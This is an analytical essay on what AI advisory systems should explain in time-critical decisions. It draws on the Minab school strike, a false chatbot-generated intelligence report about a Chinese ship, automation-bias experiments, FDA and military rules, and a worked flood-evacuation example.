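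The most detailed account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still classified it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

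An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the military's main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database.

The old classification then went into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Users can ask it for lists of targets of a particular type, ranked by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

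The public does not know what Maven's users saw beside that recommendation. A faithful explanation could have been very simple: the site belonged to the Guard's naval division, which was high on the list of US Central Command, the command running the operation. That explanation would have been correct about why the software proposed the target, but it would have made the strike look more reasonable, because the mistake was in the record and not in the reasoning that followed from it.

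#### How much time there was

In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average describes only the pace of the strikes, and how long anyone had to review the school is unknown.

Unlike Petrov and the Patriot crew, the military was not rushed by an apparent attack. The officials blame the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Someone could have checked the building at any time in the preceding nine years, but *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes sense for finding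 missile launchers before they move, but it is a poor way to identify old military buildings that now have children in them.

#### Warnings that people expected, and warnings they had

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. The belief would have been dangerous, because someone who thinks software checks for old data will take the absence of a warning to mean the data is current.

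As an invented example, suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are misclassified, and staff believe the software catches 80% of such mistakes. If it raises no warnings about misclassification, they will expect very few mistakes to remain, perhaps four at most. But if the software doesn't check for misclassification, all 20 are still on the list. Anyone who used Maven believing it caught such mistakes would have had less reason to check the list than someone with no software.

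CNN reported in July, however, that warnings did exist. The Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two said the commanders did so for "expediency". One source told CNN that "it was obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

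Both accounts could be true, since the commanders who approved strikes may have known about the warnings while staff below them relied on Maven to raise them. Officials may also be shifting blame, either to the software to protect the military or to the commanders to protect whoever chose or supplied the software. Settling this would require the records of who saw which screen.

If commanders did see the warnings, showing them the age of the data was not enough, possibly in part because the warnings were too common. Aydogan reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. If 400 of 1,000 targets carry the same warning, a commander who wants to strike the next morning has 400 sites to recheck, and nothing marks the school as more doubtful than a remote airfield. The analyst's 2019 note would have been much more useful because it was specifically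 about the school.

Other people might also have caught the mistake. A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders, but their reviews are not independent if they all rely on the same database entry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had also reduced Central Command's team for assessing danger to civilians from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school, though they might not have noticed the problem if they had.

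#### Whether the AI was at fault

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for vouching for the data in Maven or finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that staff who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

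This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but a weaker answer to whether Palantir should have foreseen how people would use the software. Several former senior military officials work for the company, and some of them have high-level clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. Nobody has shown that these employees knew staff expected warnings, but if they did, the company could have corrected that expectation.

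After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. Such checks were therefore possible, at least by later in 2026, but that does not prove Palantir had a duty to supply them in February, or that they would have caught this error without access to the analyst's note.

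People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after CIA officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. By Santoro's test, the Minab strike was mainly a failure of data, since a person working from the same record could easily have made the same mistake. AI may still have made the mistake more likely by producing the lists faster and encouraging staff to check less. The public evidence does not establish whether it did, whether the school would have been on a list compiled by hand, or whether a language model had any part in the recommendation.

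#### Who has answered for it

The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the embassy bombing. Nobody in the American government has publicly accepted responsibility for Minab. In March, Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the inquiry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, the Pentagon also referred The New Arab to Central Command, which did not reply.

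The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. The mission can question and judge but cannot impose a penalty, so it is at most part of a forum in Bovens's sense.

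The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. By early December there was still no sign of a public release. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

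In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg's sources also say Maven informs human decisions. But a person's final approval doesn't show whether they saw the warnings, had time to act on them, or believed the software had already done the checking.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026), a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that spring, during the same war. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

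Ynetnews adds details to CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

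Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board, so they halted the operation.

The second use of AI may have been as harmful as the first. A chatbot's answer looks like something to check when it is on an analyst's screen, but in the format of an official report it looks as if an analyst has already checked it. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated, so the report evidently had not made it obvious. A human author can also make a guess look official, but AI can produce the polished version almost instantly, without anyone having to review the evidence while writing it.

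Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. That fits this case, though people would probably have been ready to believe the claim anyway during a war that already involved fears about nuclear weapons.

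This account relies entirely on unnamed sources, and some parts have more support than others. According to CNN's breakdown, relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four sources described plans to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Even if the boarding had gone ahead, China might have responded with protests rather than force.

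Nobody has said publicly what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating points out that how officials found the error is also unknown. They may have had a procedure for checking such reports, or one person may have asked a good question, and the difference affects how likely they are to catch the next false report. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the information about the manifest responded to CNN, so the public doesn't know whether anyone was held accountable for the mistake.

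### What people needed to see

An explanation of the machine's reasoning would have helped in some of these cases and been useless in others.

| Error | Would the machine's reasoning have exposed it? | Would the source and age of its facts have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on clouds taken for missiles | Probably, if it showed the bright spots and the angle of the sun | Partly, since only one new satellite system had reported them |
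| Tornado taken for a missile | Possibly, if it showed how broad the criteria were | No, the radar data were seconds old |
| Ballistic missile that did not exist | Unclear | Unclear |
| School taken for a military site | No, the reasoning followed from the old classification | Yes, especially with the analyst's note |
| Ship's cargo misidentified | Possibly, if the explanation was faithful | Probably, if the report named the chatbot and quoted the manifest |

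The Tornado shootdown is the best case for having the computer explain its reasoning. The computer misinterpreted fresh data, so a timestamp would not have helped the Patriot crew. They might have hesitated if the screen had shown that the object matched a general profile for anti-radiation missiles but no type that Iraq was likely to have. They had only a minute to decide, which was enough time to read one such line but not a detailed account of how the computer classified objects. They also needed training that made hesitation acceptable.

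Petrov's case is similar, except that he already knew enough to doubt the warning. Seeing that the supposed launches were bright reflections would have given him a much better reason than the count of only five missiles, and a safer one, since a real attack might one day begin with that many.

For the ship, a written rationale could have made matters worse, because the chatbot might have produced a convincing paragraph about why the cargo was suited to nuclear weapons, and the analyst could have pasted it into the report. The exact line from the manifest, shown next to the chatbot's interpretation, would have been more useful, because a specialist could have compared the two without knowing how the chatbot worked. But if the manifest itself was false, comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

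At Minab, someone needed to know only that the classification was old and that an analyst had seen signs of a change. No advance in reading a model's internal reasoning would have supplied either fact. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had already been warned that their data was old and approved the strikes because checking it would have slowed them down. Officials stopped the operation against the ship because somebody looked into the report in time.

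## What an advisory system in a crisis should have to explain

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether a British jet was a missile. An explanation that would help a doctor who has an afternoon to decide may be useless to people with so little time. What an advisory system should have to explain therefore depends partly on how haste affects judgement.

### Puzzles against the clock

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

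In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only half of the puzzles, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer four times out of five. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

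In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. "Regular users" in the table are people who asked the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles regular users solved when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Puzzles regular users solved when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
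| Right answers that people adopted after asking | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong answers that people adopted after asking | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People solved fewer puzzles under the time limit whether or not they used the chatbot, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. They did not adopt more of the chatbot's wrong answers. In the last two rows, they seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, but that change was not statistically significant.

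Shaw and Nave found more surrender under time pressure only when they combined all their experiments. Their measure compares how often people adopted a wrong answer with how often they rejected it and then solved the puzzle. From their figures, the rejection rate for wrong answers works out to about 24% without time pressure and 20% with it, a small difference. But about three-quarters of the rejections led to the right answer when people had time, and fewer than a third did when they were in a hurry. A hurried official may likewise sense that a recommendation is wrong and still choose something just as bad. She has more training for floods than these volunteers had for puzzles, so the figures themselves probably do not apply to her.

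### Doctors with two minutes

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 people who are used to working under time pressure, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors. They judged 12 cases from the records of a children's hospital. For each case, they heard a spoken report of about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

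Everyone worked on some cases without AI. In others, a display collected the facts from the report as they came in and marked abnormal vital signs. In the rest, the same display also showed a recommendation when the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

With the facts and the recommendation, the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI. The facts alone brought no significant improvement. But the difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation caused the improvement. Many doctors also settled on an answer while the report was still running, when the two displays were still the same. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that later brought a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases that brought only facts. The recommendation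 cannot have caused that difference, which is another reason to doubt that it was responsible for the improvement.

In about a third of the decisions for which the AI had a recommendation, it also came too late, after the doctor had answered and moved on. Earlier recommendations would have been in time for more decisions, but the system would have had fewer facts to base them on.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe two older experiments with non-experts that help explain the effects of time pressure. In one, people saw a prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to adjust enough when it was wrong. In the other, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. Time pressure seems to make people stick with whatever came first. Asking the official to judge the case before she sees the advice can help when she has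 time, but it could therefore make her cling to the normal gauge reading when she does not.

### What to settle before the river rises

An official cannot learn in an hour what an advisory system is for and how often it fails. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends that developers of certain advisory programs give doctors this kind of information in plain language. A flood authority could ask for the same and add its own requirements.

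| What the authority should have | Why | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's objective | The fewest expected deaths and the fewest people in the water can require different orders | The FDA recommends stating a program's purpose; asking for the objective as well is an inference |
| Its error rates in comparable conditions, with needless evacuations and missed floods counted separately | The two errors do very different harm | The FDA recommends reporting test results; separating the errors is an inference |
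| Its known limits, such as treating any road not on the closure list as open | The official may know of a closure that the advisor does not | The FDA recommends stating which inputs a program needs and how good they must be |
| A written list of who checks what | Each person may assume that another has checked | Mastrianni and colleagues recommend written policies on responsibility; a list of checks is an inference from Minab |
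| Rehearsals with planted errors | People seldom find out in ordinary work that they followed bad advice | Shaw and Nave's third experiment; applying it to officials is an inference |

Error rates are the hardest to supply. Twenty correct recommendations cannot rule out an error rate of 14%, and to rule out 5% by the same standard the authority would need 59 comparable floods without a mistake, which is more than any town has. The developer would have to run the advisor on old floods from other rivers and on simulated ones, including some with closed bridges and late data. Simulations can reveal that the advisor fails when the closure list is out of date, but they cannot establish how often it will fail in a real flood, so the authority should not treat a simulation score as a measure of that.

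The list of checks should also include anything that nobody checks. Staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. A signed statement from the developer that Maven did not do this would have corrected that belief. For the flood advisor, the list might show that the duty officer checks the road crew's telephone number, the dam operator checks the reservoir level, and the software checks the age of every reading.

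Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the best evidence for rehearsal. They paid some of their 450 participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who received neither payment nor feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, so they hadn't simply become suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but a flood authority can at least provide feedback in a drill, where it knows which recommendations are wrong.

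### What belongs on the screen

At two o'clock the official needs much less. Her screen could look like this.

| Item | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Evacuate the town over the bridge, starting by 15:00 |
| Confidence | 70% chance of flooding by 20:00. Route not confirmed |
| Facts it depends on | Reservoir level: dam sensor, 06:10. Bridge open: highway authority's list, 12:00 |
| Missing | No reservoir reading since 06:10 |
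| What would reverse it | Bridge closed, or reservoir a metre lower |

The confidence line covers the flood forecast and the route separately, because the advisor could be right about one and wrong about the other. Where the authority has enough test results, it should base the percentage on how often similar forecasts proved correct, not on a language model's stated confidence.

This screen should show only facts that would reverse the recommendation if they were false. The FDA advises developers to put the information that matters most to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader, and to show when an input is missing or corrupted. Mastrianni and colleagues left missing information off their display and suspect that showing it might have made doctors consider whether to wait. They also suggest telling people how likely a missing fact is to change the recommendation and how long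 it would take to get. Most of the 19 doctors they surveyed wanted to see the recommended treatment, its probability and the patient information behind it, but nobody has yet tested whether this combination of items improves decisions. The layout is inferred from these suggestions and from the military cases, in which knowing the source and age of a fact would sometimes have exposed the error.

Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should fill in the sources and times from the provenance record. It should also rerun the advisor with altered facts to find what would reverse the recommendation. This screen should not include a paragraph arguing for evacuation, because evaluators at MIT Solve followed written arguments for a recommendation even when the arguments were bad. This too is an inference, since those evaluators were judging funding proposals, not deciding whether to evacuate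 people.

### An hour, ten minutes and thirty seconds

How many of these facts the official should check depends on what the delay would cost. Suppose she doesn't know whether the bridge is still open. With the invented figures used earlier, she expects 10 deaths if she evacuates by a usable route, 44 if she sends cars to a closed bridge, and 28 if residents stay on their upper floors. Let c be the chance that the bridge has closed since noon. If she would otherwise evacuate, calling the road crew lets her keep people at home when the bridge is closed, and on average this prevents

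(44 − 28) × c = 16c deaths.

If a call takes t minutes and each minute of delay causes d deaths, she should make it when 16c is greater than d × t. At c = 10%, the call saves 1.6 lives on average. With an hour left, each minute of delay might cause 0.05 deaths, so a ten-minute call would cause 0.5 and is well worth making. With ten minutes left, each minute might cause 0.5 deaths. A ten-minute call would then cause 5 deaths, but a two-minute call over a direct radio link would cause only 1.

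| Check | One hour | Ten minutes | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the screen | All of it, 2 minutes | All of it, 1 minute | The recommendation and any warning |
| Write down her own view first | Yes, 2 minutes | No | No |
| Ask the road crew about the bridge | Yes, 10 minutes | Yes, 2 minutes by radio | No |
| Ask the dam for a new reading | Yes, 10 minutes | Yes, if a colleague calls meanwhile | No, automatic sensors only |
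| Run the advisor again with a changed fact | Yes, 5 minutes | Only if the software has done it already | No |
| Ask a second official | Yes, 10 minutes | No | No |
| What she can still order | Evacuation of the whole town | Evacuation of the streets by the river | A siren that sends people upstairs |

In the first column, the checks take 39 minutes when done one after another, which leaves 21 minutes for giving the order and for unanswered calls. She can also call for buses before she starts checking, since she can send them back. In the second column, the bridge check is possible only because the authority installed a radio link before the flood.

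If the dam suddenly gave way, she would have thirty seconds, which is too short for any check that could change her mind, so a rule agreed in advance should replace her judgement. The same applies if she has ten minutes but the radio fails. The rule might tell her to sound the siren whenever the advisor reports a breach and two separate sensors below the dam show the water rising. It should also list exceptions, such as a test that the dam operator has announced.

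The authority can work out such a rule calmly, from the harm each error does. Suppose a needless siren causes 0.1 deaths on average, because some people fall on the stairs and others ignore the next siren, while a siren before a real breach saves 50 lives. She should sound it if the chance of a breach, p, satisfies 50p > 0.1(1 − p), which means p is above about 0.2%. If the siren went off every week, people would stop listening and each false alarm would do more harm, so the second sensor is worth having.

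Where acting on a false alarm is the worse error, the default should instead be not to act. Petrov's superiors would have needed a rule that forbade a launch based on an unconfirmed warning from a single system. Either way, whoever approves the rule should be accountable for its content, and the official only for whether she followed it. An authority that gives her thirty seconds and no rule can't fairly tell an inquiry afterwards that the decision was hers. These conclusions are inferences from the arithmetic and from Shaw and Nave's finding that hurried people who reject bad advice rarely find the right answer.

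### A record of the advice and of the response

A provenance record shows an investigator what the advisor requested and received. The investigator also needs to know what the official saw, when she saw it and what she did next.

The trauma experiment shows why the times matter. In 132 decisions, a doctor's final answer matched a correct recommendation displayed by the AI. In 88 of these, or two-thirds, the doctor had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. A record of only the recommendation and the final decision would make it look as if the doctors had followed the AI every time. An inquiry into a wrong decision could make the same mistake and blame the advisory system for an order the official had already decided to give, or blame the official for blindly following the system.

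The record should therefore contain

- the version of the model, its instructions, and everything it received
- each screen exactly as it appeared, with the time
- the calls and other checks that the official made, and what she learned from them
- her decision and a one-sentence reason, including any doubt she had.

Software can record nearly all of this automatically, and she can dictate the last item. That matters because Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for leaving the log blank during an alarm that might have meant nuclear war. The authority should keep the record until any inquiry has ended, which may take much longer than the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act.

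A deployer can find out in advance whether its records are good enough. After a drill, it could give the record to someone who was not there, ask them to write down what information the advisor had and why the official acted as she did, and compare their account with a video of the room. If the outsider cannot tell whether she knew about the bridge, an investigator will not be able to either. This test and the list of contents are both inferences, although the list follows closely from the questions that investigators could not answer about Minab and the Chinese ship.

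### What regulators and armed forces require now

American medical law comes closest to a rule about urgent decisions. In 2016 Congress exempted some advisory software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. According to the FDA, software for urgent decisions fails that condition however clear its explanations are, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information can be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't.

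When the FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, it moved the limit on support for time-critical decisions from the condition where the 2022 version had listed it to the condition about independent review. Many readers took the deletion from the original condition to mean that urgent software was now exempt, but Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the limit still applies. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and adds that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance isn't binding, but it indicates which products the agency expects to regulate.

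The reasoning behind the FDA's rule is sound, because somebody should check a system beforehand if nobody can check its advice in the moment. The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Shaw and Nave's results only partly support that claim, but the lack of time to check is enough to justify the rule. A weakness is that the rule gives developers no reason to display sources and dates in a system that gives urgent advice, because doing so cannot win an exemption. The FDA would have to require that display when it reviews the device, or the hospital would have to require it when buying the device.

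Military rules deal more with control than with explanation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that shows them the system's status. Showing the status addresses the kind of mistake that killed Lieutenant White, the Navy pilot, because the Patriot crew that shot him down apparently did not expect their battery to fire once its launchers were ready. But the directive covers weapons, so software such as Maven, which recommends targets to staff who then plan the attack, appears to fall outside it, although a wrong target can kill as many people as a faulty missile.

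The Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's current name, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that puts speed first. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, so this wording may let the board waive some of the testing the directive requires. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to "test and evaluation", among other things, are now "operational risks". He may have meant that testing should happen faster or that there should be less of it.

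The strategy also requires the department to measure how quickly it delivers AI and how widely staff adopt it. Both figures would have been excellent even on the day an analyst used a chatbot to write the false report about the Chinese ship. Commanders would learn more about whether the tools were helping from a count of the false reports staff caught.

In 2021, NATO members committed to six principles for military AI, including clear human responsibility. According to Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the principle on explainability and traceability requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The mention of sources is useful because people at Minab most needed to know where a fact came from. But the wording does not specify who must understand the system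 or how quickly. A manual kept in Brussels might satisfy it even if the commander's screen showed only coordinates.

In October 2022, NATO set up a review board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). NATO's revised strategy of 2024 restates all six principles and calls for the use of AI "as soon as possible" where it is applicable. Members can follow the principles and still adopt AI quickly if they test systems and train staff before deploying them. If they deploy first, they are likely to postpone work on explainability, because its absence does no visible harm until something goes wrong.

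### Time, accuracy and blame

People can drown while an official reads an explanation, so an official with thirty seconds to decide should get hardly any. The trauma experiment is mildly reassuring about delay. Doctors who saw the AI's displays took no longer to decide than those who did not, and doctors ran out of time in only eight of the 816 decisions. But the study was small, and nobody had to type a justification before acting, which would have been a burden. Most of what the flood authority should require happens before or after the emergency, so it takes none of the official's time during it.

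Deployers also have some influence over how much time the official has. If the advisor sent a first alert at noon, when the chance of a flood was only 20%, she could check the bridge and the dam before she had to decide. She would receive more false alarms, but an early alert that requires only two phone calls does little harm when it is wrong.

Requiring explanations could also lead an authority to choose a worse advisor because it explains itself better. The screen described above does not show how the advisor weighs rainfall against reservoir levels, so an opaque system can supply everything on it. Some systems would have difficulty with the last line. If an advisor relies on a pattern across forty gauges, there may be no single fact that would reverse its recommendation. It should then report that, along with its record in similar conditions.

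If the authority still has to choose between accuracy and clarity, it should compare how well officials decide with each system. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time and a readable one 85%, and officials accept 95% of the correct recommendations from either. If officials catch 20% of the opaque system's mistakes, they decide correctly 87.5% of the time. To do better with the readable system, they would have to catch more than 45% of its mistakes. That is a high rate, so the authority should buy the opaque system unless a trial shows that officials can reach it.

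The objection about blame is harder to answer. Doctors in the trauma study worried about disagreeing with the AI when the hospital had stored its recommendation, and Mastrianni and colleagues note that a lawyer could use the stored recommendation as evidence in a malpractice case. People who expect this may write less down, or follow advice they doubt. Aviation has partly dealt with the problem by separating the investigation of causes from decisions about who should pay. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, though the families can still obtain the facts.

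A flood authority could copy part of that by promising not to discipline officials for doubts they record honestly. Only a legislature could guarantee that a court will never see those notes, and it might reasonably refuse. If an official wrote "bridge closed, sending them anyway", the families of the dead should be able to read it. For most officials, a full record is more likely to help than to hurt. For example, it would show that the closure list was two hours old and that nothing on the screen revealed it, whereas without it an inquiry would have little besides the official's signature.

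Records improve safety only if someone reads them even when nobody has died. Lawsuits examine only decisions that ended badly, so the authority should also review drills, evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary, and cases in which an official rightly overrode the advisor. Only these reviews can show what officials noticed that the advisor missed.
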